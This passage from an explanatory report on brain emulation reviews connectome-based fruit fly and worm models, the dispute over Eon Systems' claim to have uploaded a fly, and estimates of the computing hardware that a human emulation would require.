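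Most of these tests concern whether a particular neuron fires or takes part in a circuit. Shiu and colleagues did not expect the model's firing rates to be accurate, and they tested only feeding and antennal grooming. Models like this are useful for choosing experiments. *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* (John, 2026) describes another connectome-based model, which researchers used to pick out ten types of neuron that probably coordinate grooming.

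### Training a network to fill the gaps

Modellers can have a computer search for values that make the network perform its task, instead of giving every cell the same values. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) did this for the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, with connections only where the connectome has them.

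They assumed that all neurons of a type share the same resting voltage and time constant, and that synapses from one type to another share the same strength. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million for a network without a connectome. They played video clips to the network and adjusted the unknowns by gradient descent, the method used to train modern AI, until a small added program could work out the motion in the scene from the network's activity. The program received the activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

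Lappalainen and colleagues trained their networks without recordings of neurons, so they could test them against 26 published studies. They trained 50 networks from different starting points and examined the ten that did best on the task. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness. They also identified T4 and T5 neurons as detectors of moving edges, as experimenters had found. Networks with the same wiring but random values predicted the responses to light and darkness correctly but did badly on direction of motion. Networks trained with only a coarse map of which cell types connect also did poorly, so both the detailed map and the training mattered.

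T4c neurons respond to upward motion in real flies, but only some of the 50 trained networks reproduced this preference. In the others, T4c neurons preferred downward motion or neither direction. The networks with the correct preference had a slightly lower average error on the task (5.297) than the other two groups (5.316 and 5.357). A network can therefore do the task almost equally well with a mechanism that flies don't use. In this case, recording one cell type is enough to rule out the wrong networks, because those with the right T4c responses also had the right responses in two of the cell types that feed into T4c.

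Lappalainen and colleagues built this model's wiring by combining partial maps and repeating one local pattern across the visual field, so the network represents a typical fly. Someone trying to upload a person would need to find values for that particular person.

### How much the wiring determines

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* tests whether wiring is enough to determine a network's activity. One artificial network stands in for a brain, and a second with the same wiring but different cell properties learns to reproduce its activity. For networks performing a specific task, the connectome was often insufficient to determine the dynamics. Training can also make a network with a fly's wiring do things that no fly does. In *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026), such a network, with one adjustable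 number for each connection, learned sums such as 38 + 45.

Minnick and colleagues, by contrast, trained nothing. They applied Shiu's published values to a different fly's connectome, which includes the nerve cord as well as the brain, and tested 15 pathways whose function experimenters already knew. Seven of them behaved as expected. In general, a pathway could drive its target if it supplied at least about 2% of the target's input synapses.

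Several of the failures suggest that something is missing from the map. A fly escapes danger when a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers its jump muscles. In the animal, the giant fibre connects to its motor neuron mostly through gap junctions, which the connectome lacks. In the model, the signal did not reach the motor neuron until Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand, equivalent to at least 104 synapses on each side. Some steering neurons work by reducing the activity of the legs on one side, which is impossible when the legs' motor neurons are already silent. Adding a little random background activity gave one of these steering neurons activity to reduce.

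The model's sense of smell had a more serious fault. In a live fly, a given odour activates 5 to 10% of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about smells. In the model, any odour activated 68% of them, and most kept firing after the odour had gone. Minnick and colleagues brought the figure into a realistic range by cutting one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. They could do this because they knew the figure for live flies, and nobody would have such a figure for most circuits in a human brain.

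In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) found that trained models can be very fragile. They studied the circuit that tracks the direction a fly is facing, using connectomes of four flies and several alternative versions made from the same scans. Networks trained on each fly's wiring could store a direction to within 1.6 degrees. When they strengthened or weakened every connection by 1%, the error rose to between 10 and 28 degrees.

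The trained values did not transfer between flies, either. On another fly's wiring, the typical error was 82 to 92 degrees, about the same as the 90 degrees expected from random guessing. More worryingly for uploading, replacing the software that detects synapses changed one fly's wiring diagram about 80% as much as switching to the most similar other fly, on the main measure used. If the same were true of people, a mistake in reading the scan could alter an upload nearly as much as starting from someone else's brain.

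This is compatible with the earlier success with feeding, where changing the strength of all synapses by 30% and adjusting the sensory input to compensate still left accuracy at 85 to 88%. A feeding signal passes through a few cells and ends in a movement, whereas the compass has to hold a value by sending its output back to itself, so small errors grow. Yad and Nabila found that training the networks with noise made them sturdier but less precise. Real flies' sense of direction drifts gradually in the dark, so the trained networks may have been too finely tuned. Other circuits may also tolerate larger errors.

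### Recording activity to fit the models

Recordings from the living brain could supply some of the missing values, and it may not be necessary to record every cell. According to the fuller abstract of the theoretical work with paired networks, on the seminar site World Wide (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity, and the theory can help choose which neurons to record.

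Instruments for recording neurons have improved a great deal, but each has a weakness. Electrodes register individual spikes from several thousand neurons at once. Calcium imaging, which uses molecules that glow when a cell is active, covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex, but it blurs spikes that occur close together in time. Voltage imaging can pick out single spikes in tens of thousands of neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet recorded single spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once.

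Recording neural activity may not be enough to build a working model. If two neurons always fire together, experimenters can't tell from a recording whether one drives the other or a third drives both. They can find out by activating one of them and observing what follows. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to guide such experiments, to estimate how strongly each neuron affects others.

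The recordings and the wiring should also come from the same animal, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe such datasets as exceptionally rare. They expect recordings to keep lagging behind wiring data, because researchers can scan ever larger brains but will be able to record only a small share of their cells. For a human brain, researchers would therefore have to infer most cell properties from structure, which nobody can yet do reliably.

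### From milliseconds to days

The fly models simulate events lasting milliseconds, such as voltage changes and spikes. These events are the best-understood part of the problem because experimenters can stimulate a neuron thousands of times and compare its responses with an equation's predictions.

Synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use, over hundreds of milliseconds to seconds. Chemicals such as dopamine, octopamine and neuropeptides also change how whole circuits respond. In Eve Marder's experiments on lobster nerve cells, cited by the Russian science newspaper Troitsky Variant, such chemicals made the same network produce quite different activity. A hungry fly and a full one have much the same connectome but respond differently to sugar. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which Shiu helped to produce, lists internal state, hormones and learning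 among the things largely missing from the company's model.

Over minutes and hours, synapses undergo the longer-lasting changes that seem to store memories. Over days, cells make new proteins, grow new synapses and remove old ones. A model of a person would need all of these processes, because without them it could react to the world but couldn't retain new memories for long.

Plasticity is the least understood part. To learn the rule by which a synapse changes, researchers need to know its state before and after the change and the signals it received in between. Scanning destroys the tissue, so it can show each synapse only once. Researchers have worked out rules by stimulating cells in fixed patterns in the laboratory, but it is unclear how well those rules describe a brain during normal activity. The changes also depend on chemistry inside the cell. Sedatives and lack of sleep can impair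 memory without any obvious change in the wiring.

Errors in plasticity also accumulate. A slightly wrong voltage may make no difference a second later, but a wrongly altered synapse affects later activity, which then alters other synapses. An upload might therefore resemble the original person at first and gradually become someone else.

Minnick and colleagues added a limited form of learning to their model. Their rule weakened certain synapses from Kenyon cells when the cells had recently fired and a punishment signal was on. They ran the model in a simulated body, and all 20 simulated flies reached the source of an odour before training, but none did afterwards. In the model as first built, however, the punishment signal had nearly the same effect without the odour, because most of the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. The flies learned to associate the punishment with the odour only after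 the researchers corrected the overactive synapses. The researchers also chose which synapses could change and supplied the punishment signal themselves, whereas dopamine neurons deliver it in a live fly.

### Forty years with the worm's map

*C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and a connectome dating from 1986, so it should be the easiest animal to emulate. It still has no faithful emulation, mainly because the wiring explains less of its brain activity than people had hoped. Shiu and colleagues note that when experimenters stimulated neurons in live worms and followed the signals with calcium imaging, anatomical connections did not predict the spread of activity well. Some signals travel outside the synapses, as chemicals that reach cells with no direct connection to the sender. Most worm neurons also respond with smoothly varying voltages instead of spikes, so a spiking model like the fly's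 does not suit them.

Researchers have made partial models of the worm. Some are whole-brain models fitted to neural recordings. Another, BAAIWorm, combines detailed models of neurons with a simulated body. According to *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), BAAIWorm represents one kind of behaviour and shouldn't count as a digital twin of the worm's whole nervous system.

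Part of the explanation may be lack of effort. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and they note that the field has no standard test for whether a model has succeeded. They recommend collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same individual worms, zebrafish and flies, then finding out which details a model can leave out. With optogenetics, experimenters could in principle activate the worm's neurons one by one and measure the effect on all the others. These measurements would supply much of what the 1986 map lacks, but they would not show how the worm learns.

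### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large European projects started with much bigger brains. The neuroscientist Henry Markram launched the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005 to build detailed simulations of mammalian brain tissue. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in roughly a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex. The team had no connectome for this tissue, so they measured the shapes and electrical behaviour of cells from many rats, packed digital versions into a virtual block, and used statistical rules to place the synapses.

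The simulation reproduced several patterns of activity that experimenters had seen in real cortex. It also gave other researchers a large collection of cell models and software. But it was a plausible piece of generic cortex, not a copy of a particular rat's, and it had no behaviour to compare with an animal's. The project closed at the end of 2024 without simulating a whole mouse brain at this level of detail.

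In 2009 Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in 2013 with this as a prominent goal and a planned budget of about a billion euros. The following year hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and the EU reorganised the project. It ended in 2023 after spending roughly 600 million euros. It produced detailed atlases of the human brain, a shared research platform called EBRAINS, and computers with brain-inspired chips, but not a working model of a human brain.

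Larger simulations since then have relied on similar guesswork. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* discusses a spiking model of a whole human hemisphere. The model's local wiring follows a standard cortical blueprint, and its long-distance connections come from brain scans, with predictions filling in the details. Such a model shows that computers can handle this scale, but it provides little evidence that its parameter values are right.

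Some researchers now expect to emulate smaller animals first. In May 2026 the Allen Institute in Seattle reported estimates that full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish could take three to eight years. For mice, it described models of regions such as a 230,000-neuron column of the visual cortex. The fly's wiring has already been mapped, so meeting the forecast for the fly depends mostly on finding the cell properties and learning rules that the map leaves out.

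## Brain models in simulated bodies and virtual worlds

A brain model with accurate cell properties and learning rules would still need a body to move and surroundings to sense. An animal's brain sends commands that move the body, the movement changes what the eyes, feet and antennae pick up, and those signals shape the next command. A model without a body receives only the signals that a researcher injects, and its output has no effect on what it receives next.

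### Why the body matters

Minnick and colleagues measured the importance of this loop by running their connectome model in a simulated fly's body. They let the fly walk to sources of an odour and recorded the commands to its legs. Then they rotated the fly's starting direction by 30 degrees and replayed the recording in place of the network's output. The fly reached 2% of the sources, because the recorded commands soon stopped matching its position. With its senses connected, it reached 94% from the same rotated start.

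Much of the control of an animal's body also happens outside its brain. In the brain-and-nerve-cord map that Minnick and colleagues used, sensory and motor neurons that serve the same body part form local loops. Neurons running to and from the brain link these loops, and the brain regions for learning and navigation seem to supervise them. In The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior*, Rachel Wilson, a Harvard neurobiologist who helped make the map, compared earlier connectomes to "a brain in a vat".

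Researchers disagree about how much of the real body a simulated one has to reproduce. Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) argue in *The digital sphinx* that a model is meaningless unless its inputs and outputs connect accurately to the animal's sensors and muscles. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, writes in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that human uploads could probably replace some bodily control with generic software, because people who want to be uploaded care mainly about their thoughts, memories and feelings.

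The two positions suit different goals. A generic gait would ruin a study of how flies walk, but it might not matter to a person who wanted to keep their memories. But a person's brain has adapted to one particular body, so an upload would have to either receive signals in the form its brain was used to or learn to use a new body, and current brain models are worst at learning.

### Bodies that move without a brain map

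Engineers can make a simulated animal move convincingly without modelling its brain. NeuroMechFly, from the Swiss university EPFL, is a virtual fruit fly with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly. It runs in MuJoCo, a program that simulates forces and contact. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* (2024) describes a second version with simulated eyes and a sense of smell. This version could follow a moving object, walk over rough ground towards an odour while avoiding an obstacle, and keep track of its position using feedback from its legs.

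Researchers at Janelia and Google DeepMind built another virtual fly, with 67 body parts and models of how its feet grip surfaces and how air pushes on its wings. They then trained an artificial neural network on recordings of real flies to turn commands, such as walking at 2 centimetres a second, into detailed movements. The virtual fly can walk, turn and fly, and use its eyes to steer in flight. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), project leader Roman Vaxenburg called the network "a little brain", but none of it was based on a fly's wiring. The team hoped to replace it later with the connectome of a nerve cord.

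BAAIWorm, the *C. elegans* model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, starts from simulated neurons, which drive a soft simulated body. The body's position in a virtual environment determines what the neurons sense next. The simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical, as real worms do. The researchers also altered the network's structure to see how its activity and the worm's movement changed. BAAIWorm is therefore closer to an emulation than the Janelia fly is. The fly has a more impressive range of movement, but how well a simulated animal moves reveals very little about its brain.

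### How Eon's virtual fly works

In March 2026 Alexander Wissner-Gross, a cofounder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly. The fly walks across a sandpit towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust from its antennae, then walks on and eats. Lights representing neurons flicker beside it. Michael Andregg, the company's chief executive, then announced on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

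The explanation that Eon Systems published on 10 March describes a loop of four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world activates sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg or the proboscis activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model, which is the one that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads the activity of a few hand-picked cells, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Two types, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering. Another, oDN1, controls forward speed, and others start grooming. The motor neuron MN9 starts feeding.
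4. Ready-made controllers turn these signals into movements of the NeuroMechFly body for another 15 milliseconds. The fly's senses change, and the loop repeats.

| Part of the fly | Source | From the connectome? |
|---|---|---|
| Connections between brain neurons | FlyWire's map of a female fly | Yes |
| Behaviour of each neuron | One simple equation, the same for all | No |
| Neurons that respond to sugar or dust | Earlier experiments on live flies | Partly |
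| Strength of the sensory signals | Eon's choice | No |
| Cells to read out, and their effect on the body | Eon's choice, guided by experiments | Partly |
| Leg movements in walking and grooming | Controllers from earlier work, some trained to imitate flies | No |
| Visual system | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained network | Partly, but with little effect on behaviour |
| Nerve cord | Missing | No |

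The connectome mainly contributes the route from a taste or touch neuron to a handful of output cells. This route matters because Shiu and colleagues had shown that it predicts feeding and grooming in live flies. But the brain model doesn't compute the leg movements. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do that.

Eon compared its output cells to a car's steering wheel, accelerator and brake, which let someone predict what the car will do without simulating the engine. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also explains why the video is weak evidence, since the car would look much the same from outside whoever was driving.

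Eon also disclosed that its fly has only a few senses and behaviours, and that the body has no escape response. It called the visual activity "decorative" and said it chose by hand how strongly the brain's signals affect the body. It added that the 15 milliseconds between updates may be too long for some behaviours. In Minnick and colleagues' model, signals from a looming object reach the descending neurons within 6 milliseconds, so Eon's fly could wait longer for its next update than the signal takes to cross the brain.

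### The argument over the word "upload"

Wissner-Gross called the fly the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors", as quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body*. Many neuroscientists raised objections much more serious than missing detail.

Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a critique on Substack, objects that the controllers can already make the body walk, groom and feed. A short script (groom if dusty, feed if touching sugar, otherwise walk forward) would produce much the same video. The Carboncopies Foundation added that a body designed to stay balanced can turn even random signals into plausible steps. The surroundings also make plausible behavior easier to produce, because the fly meets one simple task at a time and may have only one sensible thing to do at any moment.

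Other researchers objected to the evidence in interviews included in Techyes' *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), a copy of an article from The Verge. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted the virtual fly's behaviour compared with real data on clear measures, and said that "the fly does not fly". Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University said that the team was not even close to capturing the whole brain, because the model lacks details such as how strong the connections are.

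Andregg had claimed "91% behavior accuracy" without explaining the figure. Shiu and colleagues reported the same percentage in 2024 for their model's agreement with experiments on live flies. If Andregg's number comes from there, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons in a model with no body, not the virtual fly's behavior. Outsiders couldn't easily check the claim. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the new part, which joins that model to the body.

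A further objection is that no particular fly was uploaded. The brain's wiring came from one animal and the body's shape from another, while the visual network represents a typical fly. Nobody had recorded what the fly in the FlyWire map had learned, so the model's behavior could not be checked against that fly's.

Andregg stood by the claim. "I don't think of uploading as a binary concept," he told The Verge, describing different levels of upload. Philip Shiu, who worked on both the 2024 model and the virtual fly, was more cautious. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, he agreed that the virtual fly was not a full copy of a fly and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

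Preserving Hope replied that if Eon's fly is a partial upload, so was Shiu's model before Eon gave it a body, and so is any model that uses anatomical wiring. Andregg is right that copies can be more or less complete, and a partial upload is a reasonable goal. But his announcement said that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, without saying how complete the upload was. The simulated body also made the announcement exciting, but it added almost nothing to the part of the fly that came from a brain.

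### A worm's connectome in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's video, Bing Brunton's group at the University of Washington posted a preprint on a deliberately absurd model, a "digital sphinx" with the nervous system of a *C. elegans* worm and the body of a fruit fly. Worms have no legs, and a fly has more leg motor neurons than the worm has neurons in total.

Brunton and colleagues built a network from the worm's connectome, with connection strengths based on synapse counts, as in BAAIWorm. The fly's body has 148 sensors that measure the angles of its legs and body and how those angles are changing. They fed these signals into the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random. A separate artificial network, the decoder, turned the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's legs. They trained only the decoder, using reinforcement learning, in which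 software tries actions and adjusts to earn more reward. The decoder earned reward for matching the movements of real walking flies.

The fly walked realistically. Brunton and colleagues concluded that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without being biologically accurate, and that their sphinx reveals nothing about worms or flies. They think the worm's network worked as a reservoir, a fixed set of connections that turns its input into many varied signals, from which a trained decoder can pick the useful ones. If so, a randomly wired network would work just as well.

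The preprint did not test this. The journal eLife published it with reviews in August 2026, and one reviewer asked the team to replace the worm's connectome with a random network or shuffle its connections. Another noted that worms move by rhythmic wriggling, so their wiring might provide a useful rhythm. The worm's network might do much worse at navigating by sight, for example, than at walking.

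The sphinx also doesn't replicate Eon's fly. The Transmitter reported that Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon's account describes controllers trained by imitation and connections chosen by hand. Srinivas Turaga, whose laboratory helped make the Janelia fly, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. Until somebody tests a random network this way, the video can't count as evidence that the connectome produces the walking.

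### Scrambling the wiring

Minnick and colleagues found that simulated flies reached more odour sources with a fly's real wiring than with a scrambled version. They put 20 simulated flies through nine arenas containing 32 odour sources. With the measured connectome, the flies reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the partners of every neuron, while keeping the number of its connections and whether it excited or inhibited other cells, the flies reached 18%. A simulated animal wandering at random reached about 7%.

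The difference is large, but the connectome supplied only a number for how attractive the odour was, taken from the output neurons of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells. A hand-written rule compared the odour on the fly's left and right and worked out which way to turn. In a smaller test, flies with the mushroom body removed reached none of three sources, but every fly reached all three when the researchers set the missing number to a constant value. So the real wiring produced a suitable number and the shuffled wiring didn't, but a programmer could have set the number by hand.

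The model did worse with every steering rule switched off. Activating DNa01, a neuron that Eon uses for steering, turned the fly towards the activated side, as it does in live flies. But this again required some background activity, and in a silent network the fly turned the other way. Activating the neuron DNp09 slowed the simulated fly, whereas it makes live flies walk forward. Eon's engineers avoided such problems by deciding for themselves what each neuron would do to the body.

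Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, compared networks with real and scrambled wiring. Each network first learned to imitate an existing controller for the Janelia fly's body, then improved through reinforcement learning. When the fly had to walk straight at 2 centimetres a second, its heading was off by an average of 5.0 degrees with the real connectome and 7.8 degrees with a shuffled one. In the fastest turns, the errors were 8.3 and 13.6 degrees. An ordinary neural network with more parameters had an error of 13.9 degrees, while a network with random connections failed, with an error of 125 degrees.

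Real wiring therefore seems to give training a head start, although a shuffled network can still learn to walk. This advantage doesn't mean that the trained network works like a fly's brain. Jin and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, while Shiu and Minnick's teams treated it as inhibitory. The wiring could help even if many excitatory and inhibitory connections were swapped, perhaps because it links the right groups of neurons and training could adjust every cell's properties to compensate.

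### Flies in Doom and Minecraft

Google and Janelia's male fly map, released in September 2026, gave amateurs a complete path from the senses to the nerve cord. Within days, programmers were using it in video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, connected a simulation of the whole map to the shooting game Doom. According to Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026), his program turns each frame into signals for 3,335 visual neurons that respond to brightness and 811 that respond to colour. It then converts the network's activity into turning, moving forward or shooting.

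Flies have no neurons for firing a gun, so the programmer had to decide which cells would do it. IlSoftware.it stressed that this link does not reproduce the insect's natural control of its body. After thousands of rounds, the fly's character still hadn't survived. Wormuth said in Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) that the fly had killed an enemy but probably hadn't learned that killing enemies was the goal.

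He had tried to make learning possible. When the character is hurt, the program sends a pulse to two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of almost 4,200 connections to a cell in the mushroom body. But PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reported that he had warned there was no evidence of learning, and that an earlier version had failed tests of conditioning.

Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, put the same connectome into Minecraft. According to Huxiu's *别笑，你的游戏水平真不如一只数字果蝇* (2026), game events become input to the network, and its activity influences whether the fly flies, grooms or looks for food, through rules that people designed. Jessica Paquette connected the network to Super Mario 64, where Mario kept jumping into a wall. She said OpenAI's GPT Astra had written all of her code.

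The technology writer Aaron Leong argued in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) that the games demonstrate the map's practical value, because a mapped brain can process arbitrary input and produce useful decisions. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault enjoyed the projects but disagreed, writing in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find did not form a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in Beat Saber, a game about hitting blocks in time to music, was overtrained on one track and made little use of what it saw. Other projects trained such a flexible program on top of the connectome that the connectome was irrelevant. A simple check would be to scramble the wiring and see whether Mario hits the wall more often.

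### What would count as uploading an animal?

A convincing test would need a body that can't produce the behaviour without the brain. One of the sphinx's reviewers asked how its makers would have known that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's connectome and connected its senses properly. Running the same body with shuffled wiring, or with another species' wiring, would catch many such mistakes. The tasks should also be ones the modellers did not use for tuning, and some should be harder than walking.

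The Carboncopies Foundation argues that a model should match the animal's internal activity as well as its behaviour. It suggests checking whether a fly model's internal compass works like a live fly's and whether the model changes state as a live fly does, for example when it gets hungry. It also suggests comparing their activity when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Preserving Hope sets a stricter standard, under which an uploaded fly should do everything the original could, keep running indefinitely, and respond sensibly to situations that nobody planned for.

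A very good model of a generic fly could pass all these tests. To show that somebody had uploaded an individual, the test would have to begin before the scan. Researchers could train some live flies to avoid one odour and others to avoid a second, then scan them all. A separate team, unaware of each fly's training, would build every model by the same procedure and see which odour it avoided. A model with no memory of the training would be right half the time by luck, but the chance of ten such models all being right would be only 1 in 1,024.

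Mapping ten connectomes would be expensive, so the first attempt would probably cover only the parts of the brain that store and use memories of smells. Even then, today's models would probably fail to reproduce what a fly had learned, because they set the strength of a connection by counting its synapses, whereas a fly learns to avoid a smell by weakening synapses in the mushroom body. If that weakening doesn't change the number of synapses, models of flies that had learned opposite lessons could reflect neither lesson.

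## The computing power needed to run a human emulation

A model of a fruit fly's brain fits easily on a single modern graphics chip (GPU). A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons, so emulating one would take an enormous computer, even if scientists had solved every scanning and modelling problem.

Engineers measure a computer's speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. An emulation runs in real time if the computer takes one second to simulate one second of brain activity. Memory also limits speed, because a chip can only work quickly on numbers in its own high-speed memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of it. Programmers have to split a larger model across many chips, which must keep exchanging signals.

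### How much detail to model

In their 2008 roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power and memory needed to emulate a brain at each level of detail. For each level, they also forecast a range of years for when a million dollars would buy enough computing power. The earlier year follows the trend for supercomputers, and the later year the slower trend for ordinary computers.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (petabytes) | Affordable for $1 million |
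|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 0.05 | 2008–2023 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical activity in every branch | 10²² | 10 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of chemicals in cells | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 2044–2087 |
| Locations and states of protein complexes | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | 2063–2119 |

According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, the emulation levels that participants in the 2007 workshop considered most plausible need 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, a ten-million-fold range. The supercomputer forecast has proved too optimistic about price. The American supercomputer El Capitan has passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical price of a leading supercomputer at about 600 million dollars, not the one million in the forecast.

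Zanichelli and colleagues narrowed the question to two reference scenarios. The simpler one uses integrate-and-fire neurons, like those in the fly model. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and gives each synapse a supply of neurotransmitter that runs down with use and then recovers. Both leave out long-term plasticity, neuromodulators and glia (the brain's supporting cells), so neither emulation could form new memories.

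The detailed scenario needs about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, roughly 700 times less than the roadmap's figure for electrical activity in every branch. Most of the gap comes from the number of compartments per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000, one for each synapse, while the newer scenario has five. Nobody knows whether five are enough, and Zanichelli and colleagues say a highly detailed model might need hundreds.

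### From 200,000 chips to a memory limit

In the detailed scenario, the emulation updates the whole brain 10,000 times a second. Each synapse takes about 8 floating-point operations per update, or 80,000 a second, so 170 trillion synapses need about 1.36 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The 86 billion neurons add only 0.03 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

An H100 can do about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s on paper, but only with circuits designed to multiply large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what a language model does. The brain's wiring is sparse and irregular, so an emulation would have to use the chip's general-purpose circuits, which manage 67 trillion. The sum is then

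(1.4 × 10¹⁹) / (67 × 10¹²) ≈ 200,000 chips.

Even this is too low for a program that updates every synapse at every step. If each synapse takes up 16 bytes, the chips would have to read 2.7 × 10¹⁹ bytes a second. An H100 reads about 3 trillion bytes a second, so the emulation would need nine million chips, or 900,000 if clever programming cut the amount of data read tenfold.

Most of this work is unnecessary because most synapses are idle at any moment. Between spikes, a synapse's state follows a known curve, like the fading inputs in the fly model, so a program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate the state in a single step of about 100 operations. If neurons fire once a second on average, this cuts the arithmetic for synapses 800-fold.

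The neurons can't be skipped so easily, because their voltages keep changing between spikes. Simulating them still takes 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is nearly all of the remaining total and would require about 4,400 chips. Real programs would save less, because they spend time looking up scattered data and passing spikes between chips. If the overall saving were between 10-fold and 40-fold, the arithmetic would require about 5,000 to 21,000 chips. But if each neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would require about 440,000 chips.

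Skipping idle synapses doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the computer still has to store them. An emulation that learns must also record each synapse's recent activity, which might double the storage to 32 bytes per synapse. That comes to about 5 petabytes (5 million gigabytes) for the whole brain, or perhaps 3 if programmers store many of the numbers less precisely. Holding 3 to 5 petabytes would take 37,500 to 62,500 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

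Some estimates put the requirement at 10,000 to 40,000 chips. Forty thousand chips could hold an emulation at the low end of the memory range, but 10,000 chips hold only 0.8 petabytes. To fit an emulation into that, programmers would have to store numbers at reduced precision and delete about three-quarters of the synapses, starting with the weakest. Nobody has shown that a detailed brain model would still work after this, and if some of a person's memories lie in weak connections, the deletion could erase them.

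An actual simulation provides a rough check on the higher range. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes storing 2.59 trillion individual synapses on 1,024 GPUs with 64 gigabytes of memory each. At the same density, a human brain's 170 trillion synapses would take about 67,000 of those GPUs, even without simulating any learning.

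The number of processors needed is different with newer chips such as the LX2. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer with about 45,000 LX2 processors, each with 32 gigabytes of high-speed memory and 256 gigabytes of slower memory. Storing 3 to 5 petabytes in the high-speed memory alone would take 94,000 to 156,000 of these processors, more than twice as many as LineShine has. If both kinds of memory were used, 10,400 to 17,400 would be enough, although the slower memory might keep the emulation from running in real time.

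Memory will probably remain a problem, because its capacity has grown more slowly than processing speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. Processing speed grew about 42,400-fold between the two, while memory grew only 540-fold. El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes would be just about enough for one emulation that can learn.

Neuromorphic chips, which are designed to compute only when spikes arrive, might eventually help. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth of the synapses in a human brain. Simulating the body and its surroundings would add little to the computing power needed. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a virtual world convincing to all the senses would take several hundred trillion FLOP/s, about what a handful of H100s can do.

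### Why an emulation couldn't run much faster than a person

An emulation on 40,000 H100s would have about 2.15 million neurons on each chip. Updating them once takes 740 million operations, or about 11 microseconds. In real time, an update is due every 100 microseconds, which leaves plenty of time to process synapses and exchange spikes. At five times real time, an update is due every 20 microseconds, which leaves only 9 for everything else. At ten times real time, updating the neurons would take longer than the 10 microseconds available.

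Spreading the neurons over more chips would reduce the time spent on arithmetic, but each chip would still have to wait for spikes from the others. Feng and colleagues report that a message takes 1.07 microseconds to make a single hop on LineShine's network. At 100 times real time, an update would be due every microsecond, which is less time than one hop takes.

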